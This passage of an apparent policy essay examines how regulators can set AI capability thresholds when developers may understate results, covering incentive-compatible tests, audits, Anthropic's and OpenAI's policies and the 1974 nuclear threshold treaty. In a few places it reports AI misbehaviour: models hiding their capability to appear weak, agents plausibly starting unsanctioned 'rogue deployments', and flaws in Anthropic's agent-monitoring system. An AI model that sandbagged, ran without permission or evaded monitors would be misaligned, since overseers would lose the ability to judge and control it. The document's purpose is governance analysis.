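The rule can also show that a test is too strict. Tetenov calculates a ratio of about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, which is looser than the usual standard of evidence. A test stricter than the ratio requires deters no more bluffers but rejects more good drugs. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) finds that the burden falls on effective drugs with low revenue, such as those for rare diseases.

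AI developers are in the opposite position, because applying costs little compared with what they could gain. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the cost of developing a set of biological test questions at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Running it on a new model costs a fraction of that, while a good uplift study costs millions. Training the model doesn't count as a cost of applying, because the developer has spent that money whether or not it applies.

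If applying costs $100,000 and clearance is worth $100 million, the false-clear rate has to be below 0.1% to deter bluffing. In the earlier example with a threshold of 50 points, a model whose true score is 45 would then pass only about 2% of the time. If applying costs $5 million, the rate can be 5%, and the same model passes 26% of the time. An expensive study therefore deters bluffing partly through its price, and a regulator could get the same effect by charging a $5 million fee for a cheap test.

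The rule assumes that a developer knows its model is unsafe. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) relaxes this assumption by giving the applicant only a private belief, part of which it reveals by choosing to pay for a trial. Suppose applying costs 10 and clearance is worth 100. A developer will apply only if it expects to pass at least 10% of the time. If the test passes 5% of unsafe models, then at most half of that 10% can come from the possibility that the model is unsafe. As long as the developer's belief is right, the chance that a cleared model is unsafe is therefore at most

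α ÷ (C/R)

If the false-clear rate is just under the 10% ratio, this limit is almost 100%, so it offers hardly any protection against developers that are unsure. The regulator would need a false-clear rate of 0.5% to be confident that no more than 5% of cleared models are unsafe.

A developer can also keep testing until it gets a good result, as in the earlier example of ten runs. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design rules for applicants that can stop testing whenever they like. The regulator keeps a running measure of the evidence that a model is safe, called an e-process. For an unsafe model, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the developer stops. If the regulator clears a model only when the e-process reaches 20, an unsafe model has at most a 5% chance of ever being cleared, however long the testing continues.

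The regulator can also grant permission in stages. If applying costs 10, it could allow a limited release worth 50 when the evidence reaches 10 and a wider release worth another 100 when it reaches 20. A developer with an unsafe model would expect to gain at most 50/10 + 100/20 = 10, which is no more than the cost of applying. This guarantee no longer holds if the developer runs tests in private and submits only the results it likes, so the regulator has to see every run.

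### A raised bar for reported probabilities

Instead of setting a test, a regulator could ask the developer how likely it is that the model is below the threshold, and later reward or penalise the developer according to how accurate the answer was. Statisticians do this with scoring rules. Under the Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The expected penalty is lowest when forecasters state the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 but states 0.9 raises the expected penalty by (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.04.

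This changes if the same report also decides whether the developer gets clearance. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study this conflict mainly for AI agents that ask permission to act, but they also mention regulators that rely on a company's assessment of its own risks. Suppose the regulator wants to clear models with at least a 0.6 chance of being below the threshold, and clearance is worth 0.04 to the developer, in the same units as the score. If the regulator sets the bar at 0.6, a developer that believes the chance is 0.45 can report 0.6 and gain clearance for an extra charge of only 0.0225. Every developer that puts the chance above 0.4 will be cleared.

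Lovén and Tarkoma's solution is to raise the bar until a developer exactly at the break-even point would gain nothing by exaggerating. For the Brier score this gives

bar = break-even + √prize = 0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8

| What the developer believes | Extra charge for reporting 0.8 | What it reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | Not cleared |
| 0.55 | 0.0625 | 0.55 | Not cleared |
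| 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.80 | Cleared |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.80 | Cleared |
| 0.90 | None, since 0.90 already passes | 0.90 | Cleared |

Although some developers exaggerate, the regulator reaches the same decisions as it would if it knew what they actually believed. To set the bar, it needs to know the scoring rule and the prize, but not how common unsafe models are. With a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the same break-even point and prize would put the bar at about 0.73.

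The exaggeration is unavoidable. If the chance of clearance rose in a straight line with the reported probability, every developer would exaggerate by about the same amount, and the regulator could subtract it. But a straight line can't clear everyone above 0.6 and no one below. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever a rule can sort applicants perfectly, the best rule is never a straight line, and that the best rule makes some applicants better off exaggerating. A regulator can get fully truthful reports by ignoring them when it decides, but then it can't use them to sort applicants.

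The exaggeration does no harm if the number is used only to decide whether to clear a model. It is a problem if insurers, customers or the public also rely on the number, because they can't distinguish a developer that believes the probability is 0.65 from one that believes it is 0.75 when both report 0.8. The probabilities that Collman and colleagues want developers to publish for each model would therefore be less informative if they also determined whether the developer needed more safeguards.

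The method also stops working when clearance is worth too much. With a break-even point of 0.6, the bar reaches its maximum of 1 when the prize is 0.16. If a false clear is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even point is 0.95 and the largest workable prize is 0.05², or 0.0025. The charge for being certain and wrong would then have to be at least 400 times the value of clearance, or $40 billion for a clearance worth $100 million. When the prize is above the limit, Lovén and Tarkoma suggest clearing only some of the developers that report certainty, chosen at random. With a break-even point of 0.6 and a prize of 0.32, the regulator would clear half of them and refuse many safe models.

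The most serious difficulty is that the regulator would need to find out, after a release, whether the model really was below the threshold. If no attack occurs, the model may have been safe, or nobody may have tried to misuse it.

The regulator could instead score the developer's forecast of whether an attack will happen, but this greatly weakens the incentive to report honestly. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of contributing to an attack and a safe one has none. A developer that knows its model is unsafe would honestly report a 0.9 chance of no attack. Reporting 1 instead would lower its expected score by only 0.1², or 0.01, whereas falsely claiming certainty that the model was below the threshold would lower it by 1 if the regulator could observe the truth. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, exaggerating would lower the expected score by only one millionth.

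A regulator would need years to detect exaggeration from a developer's record. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, the number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration of size Δ grows in proportion to 1/Δ². Detecting an exaggeration of 0.2 takes on the order of 25 outcomes, and one of 0.05 takes about 400, but a frontier developer releases only a few models a year. The regulator could instead use outcomes it can observe within months, such as whether an independent team gets the model to pass a harder test. The developer would then have a reason to predict that result honestly, but the result would only be a proxy for what an attacker could do with the model.

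### Mixtures and checklists

A regulator may want to check several dangers at once. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can exclude every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one. As in the approval tests, providers pay a fee, then receive a licence whose value depends on the evidence. The regulator sees only the system's outputs. Singh and colleagues prove that exact separation is possible only if the set of non-compliant evidence is convex, meaning that every mixture of non-compliant evidence is also non-compliant, and includes its own boundary.

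A checklist of separate limits usually fails this condition. Suppose a system must score below 50% on dangerous biology questions and below 50% on dangerous hacking questions. One model gets 70% in biology and 10% in hacking, and another gets the reverse. Each model breaks a limit, but if the provider sends each request to one of the two at random, the combined system gets 40% on both and passes.

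The combined system is still dangerous, because anyone who asks the same biology question twice has a 75% chance of getting at least one answer from the model that is good at biology. But if the regulator sees only whether each single answer is right or wrong, it can't distinguish this system from a single model that gets 40% on both subjects, so it has to clear both systems or refuse both.

Singh and colleagues' cautious solution is to treat every mixture of non-compliant evidence as non-compliant. In this example, the regulator would refuse any system whose two percentages add up to 50 or more. The provider couldn't get around this limit by mixing models, but the regulator would also refuse a model that gets 30% on both, even though the original checklist allows it.

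In one example, a regulator prohibits three patterns of evidence. Each pattern has the same three possible results, but a different result has a 30% probability in each, and the other two have 35%. A provider that mixes the three patterns equally produces each result a third of the time. If the regulator compares this mixture with each prohibited pattern separately, it grants a licence, because the mixture differs from all of them. It would refuse the licence if it also prohibited mixtures.

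A rule with several conditions can still work if it prohibits only systems that meet all of them, because mixing prohibited systems then can't produce a compliant average. For example, if the regulator prohibits only systems that score at least 50% on both planning an attack and correcting laboratory faults, any mixture of those systems also scores at least 50% on both. Thresholds that describe a single threat this way are easier to enforce than a list covering different threats.

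Singh and colleagues also tested their licences on image classifiers that distinguish land birds from water birds. The regulator wanted to exclude classifiers that relied on the background instead of the bird. The fee was 15 and the maximum licence value was 250. The licence for a classifier trained to depend less on the background reached the maximum value, while the licence for one that often relied on the background never recovered the fee. The experiment shows that the method can work when the regulator can describe the forbidden behaviour and collect plenty of evidence of it. It did not involve dangerous capabilities, which are much harder to describe and test.

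### Penalties for a slanted declaration

A company can also pass an audit by misdescribing how people will use its system. In *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), a company declares what share of its system's work will come from each context, and auditors sample tasks in those proportions. The company therefore has a reason to overstate the share that will come from easy contexts. The regulator later compares the declaration with the actual traffic and charges a penalty based on a score similar to the Brier score.

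deVadoss simulated 500 artificial worlds, each with eight contexts in which the system failed between 1% and 12% of the time. The overall limit was a 5% failure rate, and the system passed if it failed no more than 11 of 400 audited tasks. The penalty weight is the number by which the regulator multiplies the score, with the value of certification set at 1.

| Penalty weight | Worlds in which the truth was the company's best choice | Chance that a system over the limit passed |
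|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 1.16% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.21% |

With truthful declarations, about 0.2% of the systems over the limit would have passed, so a weight of 10 removed nearly all the harm from lying, even though the company still did best by lying in about an eighth of the worlds. deVadoss proves that under fairly general conditions no finite penalty makes exact truthfulness the best choice. When the company shifts its declaration slightly, its chance of passing rises in proportion to the shift, but the penalty rises with the square of the shift, so a very small lie always benefits the company. The median weight that made the truth the best choice was 1.33, but in one world it was 939. A regulator can set a much lower penalty if it tolerates small lies.

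But companies in the simulation can't decline to take part, and an honest one would have good reason to. Even a truthful declaration gets a score above zero because individual tasks vary. With eight equally common contexts, the expected score is 0.875, so at a weight of 10 an honest company would pay 8.75 for a certificate worth 1. The regulator could fix this by refunding everyone a set amount, without changing which declaration is best.

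For dangerous capabilities, the main weakness is that the penalty barely depends on rare uses. Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns dangerous pathogens and the company omits this context from its declaration. The squared error is about one in 100 million, so the expected penalty is negligible even at a weight of 939. deVadoss found a similar problem with ordinary audits. If a system fails 15% of the time on 1% of uses and 2% of the time on the rest, it passes an audit of 400 tasks 85% of the time. Auditors would need about 31,200 tasks to get a useful guarantee for that 1%.

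### What the theory assumes about the developer

In most of these results, the developer knows more than the regulator about its model. This is partly true of frontier developers, which know what data they trained on and how many tests they ran. But the ambiguous results for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent suggest that developers often don't know whether a model has crossed a threshold. Penalties and application fees can still work if they apply to the claim that a model is safe, because an unsure developer then has to weigh its doubts before making that claim. A penalty only for deliberate lies would let such a developer call its model safe without finding out whether it is.

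Bates and colleagues state that their model includes no hidden action that affects the outcome. Of their assumptions, this one fits AI testing worst, because a developer can influence the test. A careless trial usually makes it harder for a drug company to show that its drug has an effect, but careless testing helps an AI developer seeking clearance, because the developer has to show that a dangerous ability is absent. In the earlier example, weak elicitation that lowers scores by 6 points raises the false-clear rate at the threshold from 5% to 33%. The cost of applying would then have to rise from $5 million to $33 million to deter bluffers from seeking a clearance worth $100 million.

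*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds its theory on the fact that a capable AI system can pretend to be weak, but a weak one can't perform tasks beyond its ability. Here the AI system, rather than its developer, is the party hiding its ability. In one example, a designer uses evaluations to decide how much a system may do. If more capable systems have goals closer to the designer's, the designer does as well as if it knew everything about the system. If their goals are further from the designer's, asking about capability is useless, and the designer should offer every system the same permissions. A developer's situation is closer to the second case when a stronger model is worth more to release and would need more expensive safeguards, because the developer then gains most from a low score when its model is most dangerous.

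The regulator also has to know what clearance is worth, since every formula above depends on it. Bates and colleagues estimate that if drug approval requires two successful trials costing $50 million in total, a company that runs them for a useless drug loses $44 million on average when approval is worth $10 billion, but gains $13 million when it is worth $100 billion. The value of clearing an AI model is harder to forecast than drug sales because it also depends on how soon competitors release their models. The developer has the best information about this value but also a reason to understate it, because a lower figure would justify a smaller penalty or fee.

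An accurate retest can support a wide range of penalties, but it also has to finish while the result still matters. METR (2026), drawing on a randomised trial of AI help in biology, concludes that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules. It identifies a shortage of skilled people, ahead of cost, as the main barrier to running more trials, so a regulator can't get faster results just by charging developers more. METR proposes running trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. These trials would give a regulator better estimates of d and f even if none finished in time for a particular release.

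Finally, a developer has to believe the regulator will keep to its rules, because Tetenov's result depends on the regulator committing to a test in advance. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models followed no such commitment. Developers also have to lose something by not applying. A drug company can't sell its drug without approval, but an AI developer that can release its model without clearance or extra safeguards has no reason to pay a fee or risk a penalty.

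These problems are much smaller for reports of high capability. A developer that says its model can do something dangerous can demonstrate it under controlled conditions, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on the developer's honesty. A regulator with few skilled testers should therefore assign them mostly to models that developers report as below the threshold, particularly those expected to be strong.

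## Threshold rules that tolerate error

Penalties and approval tests depend on a regulator that can check what a developer reports, and for dangerous capabilities it often can't. Another option is to change what a threshold does, so that a mistaken measurement causes less harm and a developer gains less from a low result. Some designs handle honest error well but do little to limit a developer's bias, and others do the reverse.

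### Several small steps

Suppose safeguards costing 100 apply to any model that scores 50 or more. A developer whose model has a true score of 52 saves 100 if it can lower the measured score to 48. Now suppose instead that safeguards costing 20 are added at each of five scores: 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The developer must spend 60 at the true score, and lowering the measured score to 48 saves it only 20.

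| True score | Reported score | Saved under one step | Saved under five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 38 | 0 | 20 |
| 52 | 48 | 100 | 20 |
| 62 | 58 | 0 | 20 |
| 65 | 48 | 100 | 40 |

An honest error also does less damage. When the model with a true score of 52 is measured at 48, it loses all its safeguards under the one-step rule but keeps two-thirds of them under the other rule.

The best objection to using several steps is that more developers will have a reason to understate their scores to stay below one, and none of them will have to do it by enough to attract attention. A developer with a model at 42 has no reason to distort the score when the only step is at 50, but gains 20 by reporting a score below 40 when there is a step there. Staff may also come to treat each step as routine and pass several without asking whether to continue.

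A sliding scale has no threshold for a company to stay just under. If the required hours of expert monitoring rose by the same amount with each point, lowering a score by four points would save the same small number of hours anywhere on the scale. This works only for safeguards that come in degrees, which excludes a yes-or-no decision such as whether to let the public download a model.

Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels are a modest version of graded duties. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for the automation of AI research, with less demanding safeguards. It had a lower threshold of this kind, AI R&D-4, which it removed in February 2026.

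### Safeguards that apply until testing lifts them

In the earlier example about liability, a developer expected to pay 12 if it released an untested model without safeguards and 25 if it tested, so it preferred not to test. Suppose the law required the safeguards, which cost 100, on every new frontier model until adequate testing showed that the model was below the threshold. Not testing would then cost the developer 100 and testing would still cost 25, so it would test even without the threat of a lawsuit, as long as someone made sure that untested models had the safeguards.

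This is a rule-out standard, so a weak test leaves the safeguards in place. It does much less about bias, because a developer whose model has crossed the threshold now saves 100 by clearing the model, and so has a strong reason to get an easy test accepted as adequate. Anthropic adopted a rule of this type in October 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with an affirmative case that its models were far enough from the thresholds. But Anthropic also decided whether its own case was good enough.

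The main objection is that developers of harmless models would have to pay for safeguards. In the example, 80% of models don't need them, but a small company that can't afford a proper test would have to add them anyway. The objection is much stronger if the default is a ban on release. For a model in the zone of ambiguity, a ban could last for years, whereas a default filter costs money but can be removed later.

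### Computing power and the calendar

Computing power and elapsed time are hard to dispute, so a lawmaker can use them to decide which models a default duty covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and advises policymakers to make sure they can change the metric as well as the threshold value.

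These triggers work best when they start a test. If a model that reaches a set amount of computing power turns out to be harmless, the developer has lost only the cost of testing it. A clearance could also expire after a fixed time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that audit findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold.

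Anthropic's first policy combined the two triggers, using effective compute and a three-month limit. Effective compute is easier to dispute than a count of operations because it includes the developer's estimate of how much its techniques have improved. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model, after finding that the three-month schedule forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods.

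A developer can't easily falsify a date or a count of operations, but it can make a model more capable in ways the count doesn't reflect. It can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or give a finished model better tools and more time to reason. The best objection to a rule based on computing power alone is that it would miss these models. A date-based trigger would catch them eventually, but perhaps months after release.

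### Fixing the effort and the tests in advance

Weak elicitation is hard to detect afterward, so a rule could require a minimum effort. Anthropic's early testing method included using 1% of compute for elicitation. An outsider could check that amount against the company's computing records without judging the quality of the prompts.

Anthropic dropped the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because new research could make such specific methods outdated. It promised instead to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. It also acknowledged that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for it to determine how large a buffer should be. Matching an attacker's effort is a better goal than using 1% of computing power, which a developer can easily waste, but only the developer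 knows whether it has met that goal.

Developers could also register their tests before a model is ready, as medical researchers register trials. The registration would list the questions or procedures, the number of runs, the marking scheme and the result that would count as crossing the threshold. A developer that registered ten runs could not publish only the lowest score.

Registration could also cover a threshold's wording. On July 8, 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. Under the new wording, constant or slowing progress doesn't count as a crossing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The next Risk Report assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15, a week later. Anthropic published the change and justified it by saying that constant progress could suggest the trend would continue rather than accelerate. Readers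 still can't be sure that the expected result didn't influence the change. Applying new wording only after the next report would remove that doubt.

A biased developer could register a test that its model is likely to fail for irrelevant reasons, so outsiders would need a chance to object beforehand. Registered tests also go out of date, which is a stronger objection. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. A developer could be allowed to add new tests if it also published the results of the registered ones.

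### Anthropic's separation of reporting from consequences

In February 2026 Anthropic tried to reduce the pressure on its findings by attaching much smaller consequences to them. Its new policy replaces the implied pause with a Risk Report, which contains the finding, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains the company's plans.

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than those covered in earlier reports. Anthropic has to describe its evidence, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It promises to acknowledge significant risks from its models even if other companies' models make the added danger small. The Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals rather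 than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it missed it.

The remaining promises to delay depend on competitors and concern "highly capable" models, which are those over the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
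| All competitors with such models can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The argument for the redesign is that the company has less to lose by being candid. A mistaken finding that a model has crossed the threshold no longer stops the company's work, and the company gains less from a slanted finding that the model hasn't crossed it. GovAI prefers an open admission to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. It also notes that no other frontier developer explains in a structured way why it decided to go ahead.

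The case against rules that attach no consequence to a finding is that potential victims are no safer if a Risk Report concludes that a model is dangerous and Anthropic releases it anyway. Crossing the AI research threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop, but it does require the company to complete ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish Risk Reports with outside review.

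GovAI suggests unconditional commitments that would be less burdensome than a pause, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. These would give a finding some consequence without bringing back most of the old pressure. GovAI worries more that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but leave out the reports.

Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally oversee all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. But if a regulator used Risk Reports to decide who must stop, Anthropic would again have a reason to write reassuring ones. Separating the reports from consequences encourages candour only while nobody with power acts on them. To impose burdensome duties without losing that candour, a regulator needs evidence written by someone other than the developer.

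### What outside testers can see and publish

METR has worked with developers under several arrangements in 2026, and its reports describe the terms unusually frankly.

| Work | What METR saw | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | The most capable internal models of four companies, with their raw reasoning, and other private information | No veto, but companies could redact their own information or leave silently |
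| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| Assessment of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic, November | Private data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that AI agents working inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR gave the companies a week's notice of the text and made minor edits, but did not need their approval for the report as a whole.

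Any company could have left the project without the public knowing, up until it approved the use of its private information. Such a rule can distort an industry-wide report just as choosing among test runs distorts a score, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected its decisions. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. A commenter on the report pointed out that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

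A company can hold a veto over a review without censoring it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers learn this only if the review is published, which a vetoed review would not be.

METR had better access for its November assessment, but the published report was more heavily redacted. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*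 (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

Good access didn't remove the measurement error either. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's threshold is partly a doubling of the rate of progress, so the interval includes values well below and well above it. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

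### Graded audits and embedded assessors

Brundage and colleagues want to make such checks routine, and define four assurance levels according to how much an audit can prove. The best current practice reaches the first level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more private information and examine the whole company. Auditors could rule out significant deception at the fourth level, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Audits today are therefore better at finding carelessness and weak arguments than at catching a developer that lies skilfully.

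Brundage and colleagues recommend two measures to keep auditors independent: standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for new ways of paying auditors and an oversight body modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials of embedded assessors, who work inside a developer with an employee's access. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The assessors could not question the model involved or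 directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessors. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the assessors work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors would tell readers whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

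These proposals focus on how companies monitor and restrict their AI agents, and on whether models behave as intended. The same access could help with capability thresholds. An assessor in the building could see every run of a test and notice if staff looked for faults only in high scores. Developers have reasons to resist, including the risk of exposing trade secrets or of an assessor finding something that leads to a lawsuit. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already accept inspectors on site, so these problems are manageable. However, those inspectors usually have a legal right to be there, while an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement.

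Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law in the US to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Each developer must hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit its compliance with the law's safety requirements. It must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

An auditor could discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. California and New York mostly leave that job to regulators, employees and watchdog groups. But a company can pass the audit with a dangerous model if its framework sets a high threshold or calls for an easy test. The developer also hires the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Illinois could reduce this conflict of interest by having a public body assign auditors and pay them from a common fund.

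### Safe harbours for early disclosure

A safe harbour can protect the people who test a model or the company that built it. Bommasani and colleagues support protection for outside evaluators, to bring out information that developers don't publish. Brundage and colleagues would protect good-faith research and audits, provided auditors follow established best practice, but they warn against creating a liability gap.

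A safe harbour might make liability more lenient for developers that make honest errors. A developer that reported a dangerous capability within a few weeks of finding it and added safeguards would not face punitive damages for having known about it. It would still have to compensate any victims.

The protection would not always be enough to make a developer test, because it doesn't pay for safeguards. It helps more when the developer fears how others will respond to the result, such as with a sudden government restriction. A firm promise of time to fix the problem before any restriction takes effect could remove most of that risk.

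The strongest objection to immunity is that it would protect careless firms. A company could release a model after minimal testing, wait for outsiders to discover the danger, and then report it and claim protection. Lawmakers could limit protection to companies that met a minimum testing standard and reported the problem before anyone else found it. The record of environmental audits also suggests that immunity is more effective when companies expect an inspection.

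### OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that would depend partly on a measurement taken before anyone tests a model for dangerous skills. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

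log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives some of OpenAI's results on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula does, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

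OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that developers could agree on successive thresholds, based on perplexity and other evaluations, and pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI thinks the main condition for passing the first threshold should be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. It reports that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, although the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other companies were applying similar standards.

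Perplexity avoids some of the errors that affect ordinary evaluations. Measuring it requires no clever prompting, so weak elicitation can't make a model look less capable, and a large enough sample of text makes random noise small. It also doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does when models answer nearly every question correctly. But nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity, and Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity to reflect larger gains in ability as models approach it.

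The main weakness is validity. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as about equally capable. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. A committee choosing the next limit would have the same difficulty predicting them.

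Comparing models from different laboratories is harder still, because the score is divided by the number of tokens, and each model's software divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −200 for each. If one model's software divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their scores are 0.80 and 1.00, a difference about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent models. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct this, but it wouldn't correct for training data. A model trained on a lot of similar code will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally able model that wasn't.

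The laboratories would also need a common sample of text. OpenAI would have to share its own sample for competitors to measure themselves against it, but then they could train on it. A neutral body could keep a secret sample and run every company's model on it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief says the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and no other company has published figures like OpenAI's.

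A developer that wanted to stay within a limit could also put its effort into reasoning and tools, which the score doesn't measure. It would need to pass a monitorability test to exceed the limit, so noise and bias could affect that test instead. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

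Mowshowitz still finds the metric highly useful and wants every laboratory to publish its scores, even if readers can at first compare only models from the same company. A sudden improvement in one company's scores could trigger extra testing even without an agreed way to compare scores between companies. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thinks perplexity is much better than computing power for this purpose because it reflects gains in efficiency.

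### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield, or explosive force, above 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT). Each country estimated the other's yields from distant seismographs, but neither could measure them well from outside.

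Weapons designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Either side could ask for consultations about such breaches.

The seismic estimates were much less certain than the designers' predictions. In the 1980s the usual figure for their uncertainty was a factor of 2, so a test of 150 kilotons might appear to be anywhere from 75 to 300. If that range was a 95% interval, and the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a test exactly at the limit had about a 21% chance of being estimated at more than 200 kilotons. A country that ran ten such tests would have complied with the limit every time, but would have had about a 90% chance of appearing to exceed 200 kilotons at least once.

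Yield estimates were also prone to a systematic bias. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion produced stronger signals than an American one of the same yield. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to Kazakhstan could overestimate the yield by a factor of about three. American analysts corrected for this but disagreed about the size of the correction. More seismographs could not resolve that disagreement, just as more test questions don't correct weak elicitation.

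In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a likely violation, but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. The Soviet Union denied it. Many seismologists thought the readings were what they would expect from a country testing up to the limit without exceeding it.

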